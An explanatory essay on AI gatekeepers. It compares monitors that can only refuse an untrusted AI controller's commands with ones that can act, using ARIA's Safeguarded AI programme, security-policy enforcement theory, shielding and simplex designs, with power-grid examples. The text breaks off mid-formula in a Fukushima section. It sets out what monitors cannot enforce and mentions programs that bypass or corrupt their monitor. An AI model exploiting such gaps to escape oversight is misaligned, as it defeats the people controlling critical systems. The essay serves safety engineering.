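# AI gatekeepers that can only refuse and gatekeepers that can act

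## What a gatekeeper is and what powers it can hold

In AI safety, a gatekeeper is a system that sits between an AI agent and a critical system, such as a power grid, and has a defined power over what reaches the critical system. The agent may be a neural network that nobody understands well enough to trust. The gatekeeper checks the network's output before it takes effect, without changing the network.

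Much of the current discussion goes back to a British funding body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) announced £59 million over four years for a programme to build an AI gatekeeper that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits for a particular job. One job ARIA had in mind was balancing the electricity grid, which cost Britain £7 billion in 2022/3.

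Gatekeepers differ in what their designers permit them to do. Some can only block actions that an agent proposes. Others can also start actions of their own, for instance when equipment fails or an intruder gets in. A gatekeeper that can only refuse appears able to do little damage and should be much easier to prove safe, but inaction can also harm grids, hospitals and computer networks.

### What "verified" means

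*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes the general architecture, which consists of a world model, a specification and a verifier that produces a certificate.

The world model is a mathematical description of the environment, detailed enough to compute what would happen if a given AI output took effect. For a power grid, it would contain the equations that link generation and demand to frequency, the limits of the lines, and some treatment of breakdowns. The model includes probabilities where engineers can estimate them. For things they can't assign probabilities to, such as much human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues propose that the model include a set of possible behaviours and that the specification hold for all of them. The model would presumably represent an attacker in the same way.

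The specification is a formal statement of which courses of events are acceptable, written in the terms of the world model. Without a world model, engineers could only write rules about inputs and outputs, such as "send no more than one switching command a second", but people care about the commands' effects, such as whether the lights stay on. A specification for a grid might require the frequency to stay above a stated value, or limit the probability that it falls below that value.

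A certificate is evidence that a small trusted program, the checker, can use to verify that a system meets its specification. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the first thesis of the ARIA programme, takes the notion from the study of algorithms. For example, someone who claims that 8,051 is not a prime number can provide the factors 83 and 97. Finding them takes some work, but a single multiplication confirms the claim. For a controller, the certificate might be a Lyapunov function. This assigns a number to every state of the system, much like stored energy, and the number keeps falling along every path the world model allows until the system settles. A powerful AI can search for such a function without having to be trusted, because a false certificate fails the check whoever wrote it.

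In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's second thesis (May 2026), Ammann concludes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specification and the assumptions around it, so people have to audit these carefully.

So "verified" means only that the checker accepted a certificate for this system, against this specification, in this world model. Dalrymple and colleagues also admit weaker evidence than proof, such as an estimated bound that converges on the truth as computing time grows. A verified controller can still cause a blackout if the specification left out the thing that went wrong, or if the real grid departs from the equations. Ammann adds that the proof has to be about the system that is actually running, and that an outside party needs some reason to believe that it is.

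Dalrymple and colleagues calculate how errors in the world model affect a guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step and the proof covers n steps, the system meets its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and the controller takes one step a second, this lower bound is about 92 per cent for a day of operation and practically zero for a year. The actual probability may be higher, since a wrong model need not lead to harm, but the guarantee can weaken quickly. One remedy they offer is to deploy a system for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or the operation moves to a safe mode.

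### Where a veto can sit

A gatekeeper can veto the release of a model, the deployment of a whole controller, or individual actions as the agent proposes them. Dalrymple's thesis includes all three kinds of veto, which differ greatly in what they allow to happen afterwards.

In the most familiar case, a gatekeeper can veto a model's release. Evaluators put a finite set of questions to the model and estimate how often its answers are unsafe. If the share is low enough, the model is released ("then ship it", in Dalrymple's diagram). He objects that a good result gives little confidence about questions outside the set. His own programme kept the veto over release but planned to base it on better evidence. Groups of stakeholders would review the computed safety guarantees before making go/no-go decisions on any new deployment, release or publication. This veto gives no control over what the model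 does after a "go" decision.

In the thesis's main workflow, the veto applies to a whole controller. Human experts and fine-tuned AI models draft the world model and the specification together, and people review every change. A training loop then shapes an autonomous system to be easy to verify. Another AI model searches for a proof that, for every starting condition in a defined infinite family, the probability of an unsafe course of events is at most p per cent. A formally verified checker then examines the proof certificate. If it passes, the last step in the diagram is "then deploy the proven system". The controller then acts by itself, and nobody needs to check each command against the specification, because the proof was meant to cover all of them in advance.

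In a footnote, Dalrymple describes the "black-box simplex architecture", which can veto single actions. Before every action, a verifier must certify that a simple backup controller could very likely still return the system to a safe region after the action takes effect. If the certification fails or runs out of time, the backup takes over. The verifier must therefore be fast enough to run in real time. In a revised text of the thesis, Dalrymple notes that the approach is particularly useful where proving all possible cases in advance would take exponential computation.

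A checker that vets a whole grid controller has only the power to reject it. If the checker does not reject it, however, the controller gains standing authority to open circuit breakers, discharge batteries and cut off customers at any hour, without asking anyone. Dalrymple plainly intends this, since the uses listed in the thesis include real-time power dispatch that would "respond to perturbations". ARIA's original proposal is therefore not limited to refusal. How much protection such a controller gives depends on what its specification requires. The revised text is limited in this respect, because Dalrymple asks that specifications within the programme focus particularly on harm that might come from within the system itself.

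### Two mandates

While the critical system is running and commands are on their way to it, a veto-only gatekeeper can block a proposed action but cannot start one. An acting gatekeeper has affirmative authority, meaning it can also start protective actions that nobody proposed to it. This makes it a controller in its own right, and its actions can cause damage, so whoever installs it has to justify those actions as well as its refusals.

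Limiting a gatekeeper to refusals may keep the guarantee but lose the protection. For some dangers, it seems to lose very little. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, as one of the simpler projects, a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the machine refuses an order, it makes no pathogen, and an idle synthesiser endangers no one. In the same paper, they point out that disabling the controller of a self-driving car in use would not be safe, so they call for a trustworthy backup that can take over. Grids are more like cars in this respect. Whether refusals are enough also matters beyond engineering, because Dalrymple hoped that systems of this kind would eventually help to defend humanity against rogue AI, although the programme changed course in 2026.

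### A failing power station

In this simplified example, which does not model any real grid, an AI controller runs a power grid by proposing switching commands, such as connecting a line, discharging a battery or disconnecting customers. A veto-only gatekeeper passes or blocks each command.

The National Energy System Operator (NESO) runs Britain's grid at 50 hertz (Hz), meaning that the alternating current completes fifty cycles a second, and the large generators turn in step with it. When demand exceeds generation, the spinning machines supply the difference from their energy of motion and slow down. Bell (2026), in *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions*, explains the "inertia" of a power system as this stored energy, which smooths out variations in power. He adds that inertia is not strictly essential, because any store of energy will do if it is large enough and responds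 quickly enough.

Suppose the grid's spinning machines have a combined rating of 25 gigavolt-amperes (GVA) and an inertia constant of 4 seconds, which means their kinetic energy could supply their full rated output for 4 seconds. They therefore store 25 × 4 = 100 GVA-seconds, or 100 gigajoules. This is a realistic amount. The British energy regulator Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2026) approved a staged cut in the minimum inertia of Britain's grid from 120 to 102 GVA-seconds.

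A power station that was supplying 1 gigawatt (GW) now fails, and the 25 GVA are what remains. The machines have to find the missing gigawatt in their own motion, at a cost of one gigajoule every second. The frequency falls at

50 × 1 / (2 × 4 × 25) = 0.25 Hz per second.

The 2 is there because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed. Losing 1 per cent of the energy in the first second reduces the speed by only about half a per cent, or 0.25 Hz out of 50 Hz.

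Suppose the specification forbids the grid's frequency from falling 1.2 Hz, from 50 Hz to 48.8 Hz, one of the thresholds Ofgem and Bell use to grade the severity of a fall. With no other response, the frequency would reach that limit in 4.8 seconds unless something disconnected customers first. Disconnecting 1 GW of demand would stop the fall, but disconnecting half of that at the outset would only double the time to 9.6 seconds.

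Ignoring all other responses is a large simplification. Real grids have batteries and other reserves that react quickly, and Ofgem-approved policy is to keep the frequency above 49.2 Hz after an ordinary power-station failure. In Britain, losing 1 GW alone should therefore not bring the frequency close to 48.8 Hz. Worse combinations of failures do occur, and a frequency event on 9 August 2019 affected more than a million customers. The illustration leaves out the reserves to isolate a harm that happens on its own, at a time no one in the control room chooses.

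In those 4.8 seconds, the veto-only gatekeeper can only allow or block what the AI controller proposes. If the controller proposes to disconnect 1 GW of customers, the gatekeeper can let the command through and the frequency stops falling, but the controller has done the protecting. If the controller proposes something harmful, the gatekeeper can block it, but the frequency keeps falling at 0.25 Hz per second. The controller may also propose nothing, because it has crashed, an attacker has taken it over, or its training never covered the case, and then the gatekeeper has nothing to refuse. Refusing a proposal can't prevent the fall, because the station's failure caused it.

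An acting gatekeeper could open the breakers itself after, say, two seconds, with the frequency at 49.5 Hz. But a faulty sensor that shows a false drop in frequency could also lead the gatekeeper to open them, needlessly cutting power to a gigawatt's worth of customers.

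## What a veto can guarantee, and why it cannot meet a deadline

The veto-only gatekeeper could not help in those 4.8 seconds, for reasons that have little to do with electricity. Computer scientists found the same limit in software security, where a monitor watches a program and stops it before it does something forbidden. They have since worked out fairly exactly which rules such a monitor can enforce.

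### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a program

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analysed monitors that have a record of a program's past steps, observe the step it is about to take, and halt the program if that step would break a rule. Firewalls and most protective mechanisms in operating systems are monitors of this kind. They do not analyse the program's code, which might show what the program will do later or could have done instead. A veto-only gatekeeper is in much the same position with a neural network that nobody understands.

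Schneider uses "execution" to mean the whole, possibly infinite, sequence of steps in one run of a program. A policy separates acceptable from unacceptable behaviour. He narrows down the enforceable policies in three stages.

The monitor watches a single run, so it can only enforce policies that can be checked by looking at each run alone. A policy that forbids a program from revealing a secret number through its output cannot be checked this way. Whether an output of 7 reveals the secret depends on what the program would have printed had the secret been different, and the record of one run does not contain that information.

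The monitor also cannot rely on what the program will do next. Suppose a run violates the policy at some point, but one more step would fix this. The program might stop before taking that step, so the monitor must not let the run reach that point. Therefore, in any policy the monitor can enforce, no later step can repair a violation.

The monitor must also reject an unacceptable run after a finite number of steps, so the run has to go wrong at some particular point.

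A policy that meets all these conditions is a safety property, meaning that every violation has a definite moment by which something bad has happened. Schneider proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties.

One of his examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file, and it halts the program at the first attempt to send a message afterwards. In another example, a seller has taken a customer's money. A monitor can block everything the seller does except deliver, but if the seller does nothing, there is no action to block. "Every paying customer eventually gets served" is not a safety property, because however long a customer has waited, the seller could still deliver. Computer scientists call a requirement that something good eventually happens a liveness property.

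A gatekeeper on a grid would normally refuse a single command and let the AI controller continue, while Schneider's monitor halts the whole program. Schneider also considered a monitor that can either halt the program or report the error and let the program try another step. This monitor can enforce exactly the same policies as one that only halts.

### Why refusals are easy to prove safe

Schneider draws two consequences from the theorem, and they explain much of the appeal of a veto.

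If a monitor enforces a safety property, a stricter monitor enforces it too, because ruling out more executions never causes a violation. Engineers can therefore have the gatekeeper refuse a command whenever they can't tell whether it is harmless, and the proof still holds. A monitor that permits nothing satisfies every safety property, so a proof that a gatekeeper lets no violation through doesn't show that the gatekeeper is useful. Schneider warns that excessive strictness can have serious drawbacks, since it also stops executions that the original policy would have accepted.

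The other consequence is that several monitors used together enforce the conjunction of their policies, meaning that an execution gets through only if it satisfies all of them. One team could write a gatekeeper that protects the transmission lines from overload, another team could write one that protects the battery reserve, and each could verify its own part. Acting gatekeepers can't be combined this way, because one might close a breaker that the other has just opened for good reason.

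Both consequences hold only if the monitor observes every relevant step and the program can't tamper with it. Schneider points out that the first condition can take a lot of work to meet. A rule against sending messages is useful only if the engineers have found every way the program can send one, including some "buried deep within the bowels" of the system. For a grid, they would have to find every way the AI could get a breaker opened, perhaps including an email to a technician.

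Towards the end of the paper, Schneider agrees with John Rushby's 1989 argument that security kernels, the small trusted cores of some operating systems, could be useful in safety-critical systems. He writes that such systems are mostly concerned with safety properties, and he sees no impediment to enforcing these with his monitors. Someone who read only this passage might think he was recommending veto-only gatekeepers for power grids.

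A few pages earlier, however, Schneider describes a safety property that no such monitor can enforce. The policy is that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a fixed number of seconds. The violation occurs at a definite moment, but it results from time passing, which the monitor can't stop. If the policy instead sets the limit in program steps, the monitor can enforce it, because a halted program takes no more steps. Much of the protection of a grid has to happen within a set number of seconds, so his confidence about safety-critical systems doesn't extend to it.

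### Events that a monitor can only observe

Basin, Jugé and colleagues built this exception into the theory in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012). They distinguish controllable actions, which the monitor can prevent, from actions it can only observe. If an action it can only observe violates the policy, the monitor detects the violation but can do nothing about it. For a gatekeeper, such actions are unblockable events. Their standard example is the tick of a clock. Another is an administrator giving someone new permissions, which most parts of a computer system have to accept.

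They also require the monitor, besides preventing violations, to leave compliant executions alone, which is called transparency. This rules out a monitor that permits nothing, unless the policy itself permits nothing.

Two of their policies illustrate the difference. Both apply to a computer on which users log in, make requests and receive deliveries. A clock ticks once per time unit and never stops. The monitor can prevent logins, requests and deliveries, but it can only observe ticks and failures.

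The first policy forbids logins for 3 time units after a failure. After a failure, the monitor refuses every login attempt until the clock has ticked four times. The formal version of the policy requires four ticks rather than three, presumably because the failure may have happened just before the first tick, in which case only two full units have passed by the third. The monitor can enforce this policy because every possible violation is a login at the wrong time, and the monitor can prevent any login.

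The second policy requires a delivery within 3 time units of each request. A user makes a request, and the clock ticks three times without a delivery. The policy has not yet been violated, because the delivery may still arrive before the fourth tick. If the monitor halted the system now, it might cut short an execution that was about to comply. After the fourth tick, no later delivery can repair the violation, so this policy is a safety property like the first. But the monitor cannot enforce it, because a tick completes the violation and the monitor cannot block ticks.

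The monitor could avoid ever missing a deadline by refusing every request at the outset, but then it would never serve anyone, and transparency rules this out. People might still accept such a trade-off in some applications, where a cautious gatekeeper could refuse to start any process that it might be unable to finish in time. This only works if the gatekeeper controls the event that starts the time limit.

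Basin and colleagues generalise the example into a theorem. Their broader notion of safety requires that every violation already be beyond repair at some point that doesn't come directly after an action the monitor can only observe. A monitor can enforce a policy exactly when three conditions hold: the policy is safe in this sense, it permits the execution in which nothing has happened yet, and a computer can decide which finite sequences of actions can still be part of a compliant execution. Schneider had shown only necessary conditions for enforceability, whereas this theorem also guarantees that a monitor exists whenever its conditions hold.

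Another of their examples keeps the policy fixed and changes only what the monitor controls. After a failure, a system must undo all its earlier actions in reverse order before it may continue. The monitor can enforce this policy if it can prevent failures, but not if it can only observe them. In that case, a second failure that the monitor can't stop may occur while the system is still undoing those actions, which breaks the rule.

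Engineers can sometimes find out in advance whether a monitor can enforce a policy. If a finite automaton (a machine with a fixed number of internal states) can express the policy, an algorithm can decide the question and construct the monitor if one exists. An algorithm can do the same for policies written in a common logical language for rules with time limits, although the computation can become enormous. For policies expressed by pushdown automata, which also have an unlimited memory stack, Basin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can answer the question in every case.

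Whether a veto can enforce a policy depends on whether the gatekeeper controls the events that complete a violation. This differs from the distinction in Schneider's theorem, which is often summarised as saying that monitors can enforce safety properties but not liveness properties. The login policy and the delivery policy are both safety properties, but a veto can enforce only the login policy. A deadline becomes enforceable when it is counted in program steps instead of seconds, though it is a safety property either way. And in a world where time never stops, the liveness property that the clock will always eventually tick again needs no enforcement.

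### The same two policies on the grid

In the grid example, the AI controller's switching commands are controllable events, while the power station's failure, the passage of time and the fall in frequency are unblockable. Suppose the specification contains two rules. The first is that nobody may start charging batteries from the grid in the minute after a station fails. The second is that someone must disconnect a gigawatt of demand or supply a gigawatt from elsewhere within four seconds of the loss of one gigawatt.

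The rule about charging has the same structure as the login policy. The gatekeeper starts a timer when the station fails and refuses any charging command for the next minute. It does not rely on the controller, which may be faulty or hostile.

The other rule is a deadline obligation, which requires an action within a fixed time of a triggering event. If the controller has proposed nothing suitable when the four seconds are up, the rule is broken because time has run out, as with the late delivery, and the frequency is 0.8 seconds from reaching its limit. The gatekeeper can't avoid the obligation by refusing a request either, because the triggering event here is a breakdown, which it can't refuse.

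"The frequency never falls below 48.8 Hz" is a safety property, and there are two ways to violate it. The controller might disconnect a large power station for no good reason, and a gatekeeper with an adequate world model could refuse that command. Or the station might break down, and then there is no command to refuse. The gatekeeper could truthfully carry a certificate that no command it lets through will push the frequency below the limit. Dalrymple wanted specifications to concentrate on roughly this kind of harm, which comes from within the system itself. But the certificate guarantees less than the rule requires, because it doesn't cover breakdowns, and someone who reads "certified against low frequency" could easily think it guarantees the whole rule.

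### What inserting actions adds

A monitor that can add its own actions ought to do better. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) compares monitors with different powers over a program's stream of actions. The weakest can only halt the program. Others can also suppress single actions or insert new ones, and an edit automaton can do all three.

How much the extra powers achieve depends on the definition of enforcement. If the monitor must forward each action of a compliant program before it looks at the next one, and the program might attempt any sequence of actions, then all these monitors, edit automata included, enforce exactly the safety properties. Any other policy has some unacceptable sequence with an acceptable continuation. The monitor must alter the unacceptable sequence in case the program stops there, but then it can no longer reproduce the acceptable continuation faithfully.

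If the monitor can delay actions, as an edit automaton can, it can enforce any policy that judges finite runs one at a time. It holds back every action until the sequence so far complies with the policy, then releases the held actions together. Ligatti and colleagues illustrate the technique with a market where customers must pay for the apples they take. When a customer tries to take apples, the automaton holds back that action until the customer pays, then lets both actions happen. If the customer does something else first, the automaton issues a warning and the apples stay where they are.

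This theorem offers little to someone who has to protect a grid. Holding back an action can prevent a half-finished transaction but can't produce a missing payment, and when time is short, the delay is itself dangerous. Ligatti and colleagues limit the theorem to finite runs and note that delays often change what a program does, for instance when it needs the result of one action before it can choose the next.

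Insertion is more promising. In another of their examples, passengers on a San Francisco cable car must show a ticket, either before or after boarding. When somebody boards without having shown one, the monitor inserts the action of showing a ticket. If the passenger then shows it anyway, the result is the same as showing it once. Some actions on a grid can also be repeated without further effect. Opening a breaker that is already open changes nothing, so it doesn't matter if the gatekeeper opens a breaker and the controller sends the same command a moment later. But if both carry out an instruction to disconnect "another gigawatt", two gigawatts' worth of customers lose power, and the frequency starts to rise instead.

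Ligatti and colleagues list situations in which their monitors fail. The monitor may not have time to finish its computation. It may lack a password or secret key needed to perform the action. The program may be able to bypass the monitor and reach the hardware directly, or to corrupt the monitor itself.

The edit automaton, as defined, has a further limit. It moves only in response to the program's next action, so it inserts nothing when the program stops producing actions, as a crashed grid controller does. Basin and colleagues also write that it remains unclear how an edit automaton and a running system would interact, and that the research on these automata treats all actions as controllable.

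The two approaches are reasonably compatible, though. Suppose a monitor can respond to ticks as well as to the program's actions, and can carry out a delivery itself. It waits through the first three ticks in case the system delivers on its own, and if nothing has arrived, it makes the delivery before the fourth. This monitor can enforce the deadline that no veto could, provided that it can always deliver and can do so quickly enough. An acting gatekeeper that opens breakers after two seconds of falling frequency works the same way. Engineers could therefore sort events by whether a gatekeeper can suppress them and whether it can cause them, and write its mandate in those terms.

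### Refusing before it is too late

The monitors discussed so far check whether each step breaks the policy. A gatekeeper with a world model can refuse earlier, when a command would lead to a situation in which a violation can no longer be avoided.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) developed this idea for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. A safety shield can be placed before the learning program, where it provides a list of safe actions to choose from at each step, or after the program, where it replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. In both cases the shield interferes only when an action could endanger safety, regardless of how the program works or how far its training has progressed.

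Their example is a car heading for a cliff. Refusing to let it cross the edge is no use if it is already going too fast to stop. The shield has to slow the car well before anything abnormal has happened, so it must be able to identify the combinations of speed and distance from which the car can still stop.

Alshiekh and colleagues treat the problem as a game between the system and its environment. The environment moves, the system responds, and the system loses if it ever reaches an unsafe state. The winning region is the set of states from which the system can avoid losing for ever, whatever the environment does. A shield permits the actions that keep the system inside this region. The standard way to compute the region is to start with all the safe states, remove those from which the environment can force the system, on the next move, into an unsafe state or one already removed, and repeat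 this until the set stops changing.

In a simple example, a small grid has a battery that holds up to three units of energy. Each minute, an AI controller can sell one unit, buy one unit or leave the battery alone. A power station may break down once, at an unpredictable time, for two minutes. In each of those minutes, the battery automatically supplies one unit to customers, and the controller can't buy more. The system fails if the battery has to supply a unit it doesn't have.

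An empty battery is a losing position when the breakdown may still come or is halfway through. The first round removes both positions. The second round removes a charge of one unit in normal operation, because if the station breaks down before the controller buys more, the first minute uses up that unit and leaves the battery empty halfway through the breakdown. With two units and no sales, the battery lasts through the breakdown, so a third round removes nothing and the computation ends. The shield therefore blocks the controller from selling a unit when the charge is two, even though the sale would break no rule that minute and the customers would notice nothing.

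A veto is enough for this grid because the battery discharges by itself. If the battery discharged only on command, a controller that picked the right commands could still get through the breakdown from a charge of two, but a crashed controller would lose from any charge, and a gatekeeper that could only refuse commands could not help it. This problem rarely arises in reinforcement learning, because the learning program normally chooses some action at every step. A shield that replaces the program's choice also has more than a veto, because it chooses the replacement action.

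In these games, a veto-only gatekeeper can take options away from the controller, but it can't take away the option of sending no commands. It can therefore guarantee a safety specification from a given state only if the system would stay within the specification with the gatekeeper refusing every command from then on. When that holds, the gatekeeper can always succeed, if necessary by acting as the monitor that permits nothing, a rather absurd limiting case in Schneider's paper.

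A veto-only gatekeeper can still be useful on a power grid. If fast automatic reserves can cope with the loss of a power station, the gatekeeper can refuse every command that would deplete them, though the reserves still provide the protective action.

These guarantees depend on the model from which the engineers compute the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues allow the model to be coarse, which makes the computation easier, but it has to include everything the real environment might do. For example, a shield computed for a single two-minute breakdown guarantees nothing if the breakdown lasts three minutes.

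### When the specification allows some risk

Few real systems can rule out every bad outcome. If enough power stations fail at once, no battery will be large enough, and a classical shield would find no winning region. Even where absolute safety is attainable, a classical shield blocks every action that has any chance of leading to a bad state. A more realistic specification would limit the probability of a bad outcome, say to 1 per cent.

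*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that this seemingly small change removes the guarantee that made shields attractive. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model in which each action can lead to several next states, each with a known probability.

The standard shields for such models, known as δ-shields, compare each action with the safest one available and block it if it increases the risk by more than a set factor. This rule doesn't limit the overall risk. In an example from Heck and colleagues, the safest course of action has a 10 per cent chance of ending badly, and the program twice chooses between a safer and a riskier action. Taking the riskier action once, on either occasion, brings the total risk to 19 per cent, and taking it both times brings it to 27.1 per cent. If the specification allows 20 per cent, a δ-shield that tolerates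 up to double the minimum risk still lets the program take both riskier actions and exceed the limit, because it checks each action separately.

Heck and colleagues prove that the obvious repair, a shield that keeps the overall risk within the limit and otherwise leaves the program alone, does not in general exist for any limit strictly between 0 and 100 per cent. Their proof needs only a tiny model, in which a fair coin puts the program in situation A or situation B. In each it can play safe, with no risk, or gamble, which always ends in disaster. The specification allows a 50 per cent chance of disaster. A program that gambles only in A or only in B meets the specification, but one that gambles in both is certain to end in disaster.

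Now suppose the program is in situation A and is about to gamble. The shield cannot observe what the program would have done in B. If the shield permits gambling in both situations, a program that gambles in both gets through. If it blocks gambling in one of them, it interferes with a program that gambles only there and is therefore within the limit. Any shield must be either unsafe or stricter than the specification.

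The difficulty comes from the first step of Schneider's argument. A limit on probability applies to all possible runs, but a monitor observes only one. The problem disappears when the limit is zero, because in these finite models, keeping the probability of disaster at zero means avoiding every action that could lead to it. For that case, Heck and colleagues confirm that the classical shield is safe and as permissive as possible.

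Heck and colleagues offer several compromises. An optimistic shield assumes that the program would have played safe wherever the shield can't observe it, and steps in once the risk taken along the actual path exceeds the allowance. It never blocks a program that meets the specification, but it can let through one that doesn't. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the unobserved situations, which makes it safe but very restrictive. Other shields, which they call saturated, fall between the two. These are safe, but permitting any further program would make them unsafe. The same specification has many saturated shields. In the coin example, one permits the gamble in A, another permits it in B, and others divide the allowance between the two. Whoever installs such a shield has to decide beforehand where the system may use its risk allowance, because the specification doesn't settle that.

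Heck and colleagues also describe how to build towards a saturated shield from records of what a program tries to do. The shield starts out strict and permits an additional choice only after a check that the total risk stays within the limit. It may add permissions between runs but not during one, for a reason the coin example shows. If the program reached A, a strict shield could grant the gamble there and pass the check, because it had granted nothing in B. If the coin had fallen the other way, the shield could have granted the gamble in B for the same reason. Although each decision passes the check, a shield that decided this way during runs would allow the gamble however the coin fell, which makes disaster certain.

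The shields were tested on four simulated tasks, using a version of the δ-shield that limits the added risk instead of the ratio. In one task, a drone made deliveries where it could crash into other drones, and the program controlling it had learned to pursue its reward without regard for safety. The specification allowed a 20 per cent risk. The classical shield kept the risk at zero but permitted only 21 per cent of the program's choices. The δ-shield permitted everything, which left the risk at 24 per cent. A shield built from recorded choices permitted 66 per cent of choices and kept the risk at 20 per cent. In a power-management task with a limit of 1 per cent, the δ-shield again blocked nothing, and the risk stayed at 48 per cent.

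In a few cases the δ-shield happened to respect the limit while permitting noticeably more than the new shields did. Building a permissive safe shield can require many recorded choices, often tens of thousands in these fairly small simulations, and the guarantee depends on the model's probabilities being correct. Speed was less of a problem, as even the slowest shield handled about 700 queries a second.

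When any of these shields blocks a choice, it substitutes one of the safest available actions. The guarantees therefore apply to a veto-only gatekeeper only where sending no command is one of those actions.

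## What happens after a refusal

When a gatekeeper refuses a command, the system behind it still does something. A car keeps rolling after a refused steering command, and a grid keeps running at the settings from the last accepted command. The fallback action is whatever the system does instead of the refused command. Every refusal has one, even if no engineer chose it, so a gatekeeper proven to block every harmful command protects people only to the extent that the fallback action is safe.

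The fallback is trivial for the DNA synthesiser mentioned earlier, because once it has refused an order it is already in a safe state, meaning that it can be left as it is without harm. An aircraft in flight is not in a safe state, whatever its gatekeeper refuses, so its engineers have to plan for what happens after a refusal. One family of designs that does this is called simplex.

### A backup plan certified one step ahead

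A simplex design has an advanced controller, which performs well but which nobody has fully verified, and a backup controller for emergencies. The survey *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the classic version, in which a monitor switches control to a verified backup when the system is about to violate a safety constraint. In a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground, the backup is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up.

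The monitor has to switch to the backup controller early, just as the shield slows a car well before a cliff. In the classic design, engineers prove in advance that the backup will work whenever the monitor switches to it, but for complicated machines they often can't. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for this proof. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical machinery.) A checker examines one concrete plan at every step, so neither controller has to be verified, and the backup may even be wrong. Dalrymple mentions this architecture in his footnote.

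The advanced controller proposes a single command, and the backup controller adds further commands meant to bring the system to safety. The checker uses a model of the system to predict where the whole plan would lead. If every state along the way is acceptable, and stays acceptable when the last command repeats forever, the checker stores this plan in place of the old one and releases its first command. If the check fails or runs out of time, the checker keeps the old plan and releases its next command. The advanced controller regains control as soon as one of its later proposals passes.

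In the small grid from the previous section, the battery holds up to three units, and the grid needs two to get through a breakdown. Suppose the backup controller always ends the plan with "send no more commands". With three units in the battery, the advanced controller proposes to sell one. The plan "sell one, then send no more commands" leaves two units, so the checker allows the sale. When the advanced controller proposes to sell another, the new plan would leave only one unit. The checker rejects it and continues with the old plan, which is to send no more commands.

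Mehmood and colleagues prove the architecture safe by induction. In their model, the next state is

xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ, wᵢ),

where uᵢ is the command at step i and wᵢ is a disturbance from a set W that the engineers have specified. A plan is permanently safe if following it keeps the system in acceptable states for ever, whichever disturbances from W occur. Suppose the stored plan is permanently safe now. The checker either keeps it or replaces it with one that has passed the check, which is then permanently safe too. Releasing the first command leads to an acceptable state, and the rest of the plan is permanently safe from there, since a plan that is safe for ever is still safe after its first step. If the property holds at one step, it therefore holds at the next, and so at every later step. The argument relies on the checker and the model being correct, and on nothing about the two controllers.

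An induction also needs a first case, so the system must start with a permanently safe plan stored. For robots standing still, the first plan is not to accelerate. For a group of fighter aircraft, the plan is for each to fly in clockwise circles forever. Real aircraft run out of fuel, and elsewhere the paper presents circling as a way to give humans time to intervene. The small grid must start with at least two units in its battery.

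As with Schneider's monitors, a checker that rejects every new plan satisfies the theorem, but it would leave the aircraft circling. Mehmood and colleagues therefore add a second theorem, which states when the advanced controller keeps full control. Each of the advanced controller's commands must leave the system in a state from which a permanently safe plan exists, the backup controller must find such a plan, and the checker must accept every permanently safe plan.

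In simulations, the architecture worked even with unreliable controllers. When three simulated F-16s flew towards one another under an existing collision-avoidance system based on neural networks, two of them came within 175 feet of each other. With the checker added and a required distance of 1,500 feet, the three aircraft stayed at least 1,602 feet apart. In a test with fifteen aircraft, the minimum was 1,500.5 feet. Half a foot of margin is enough in a simulation that follows the checker's own flight model, but it would offer little protection in real flight.

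The guarantee covers only disturbances within W. In one of the robot tests, W allowed a disturbance to shift each component of a robot's position and velocity by up to 0.02 units per step, and the checker took about 2 milliseconds to compute everywhere the robots might end up. A push of 0.03 units falls outside that guarantee. It can leave the system in a state from which the stored plan is no longer safe, in which case the induction fails.

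Under these definitions, the checker still rejects every plan that it can't certify as safe forever. If it can no longer certify any plan, it will reject even one that would probably rescue the system, and continue with the outdated plan. Ammann proposes that systems compare incoming observations with their model at run time and report anomalies. This might reveal that the guarantee has lapsed, but it wouldn't supply a better plan.

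Adding a power station's failure to W doesn't work in the earlier illustration, where a grid without reserves loses 1 gigawatt. The stored plan is a fixed list of commands, the same whether or not the station fails. If the plan disconnects nobody, a failure brings the frequency down to its limit. If it disconnects a gigawatt's worth of customers as a precaution and the station keeps running, the frequency rises instead. No permanently safe plan exists, so the induction can't start. Mehmood and colleagues mention that the plan could instead end by handing over to a simple controller that responds to the state of the system. For the grid, somebody would then have to prove that the controller responds in time.

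The checker in this architecture can veto single actions, and it also has a small authority to act. It never invents a command, but if the advanced controller crashes, it keeps releasing commands from the stored plan. A car under its control might then steer to the side of the road and stop, even though the advanced controller never issued a command to do so. The only fallback for a veto-only gatekeeper is to send no command.

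### Fukushima Daiichi, 2011

An emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor is close to a pure refusal because it only stops the chain reaction. At 14:46 on 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the east coast of Japan while three of the six reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi power station were running at full power. The International Atomic Energy Agency reports that sensors detected the ground motion and the three reactors shut down automatically, as designed. Instruments confirmed that the control rods were in place and fission had stopped.

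The fuel went on producing heat, because the radioactive products of fission continue to decay. A textbook approximation gives this decay heat as a fraction of full power:

0.062 × (t^−0.2 − (t + T)^−0.2),

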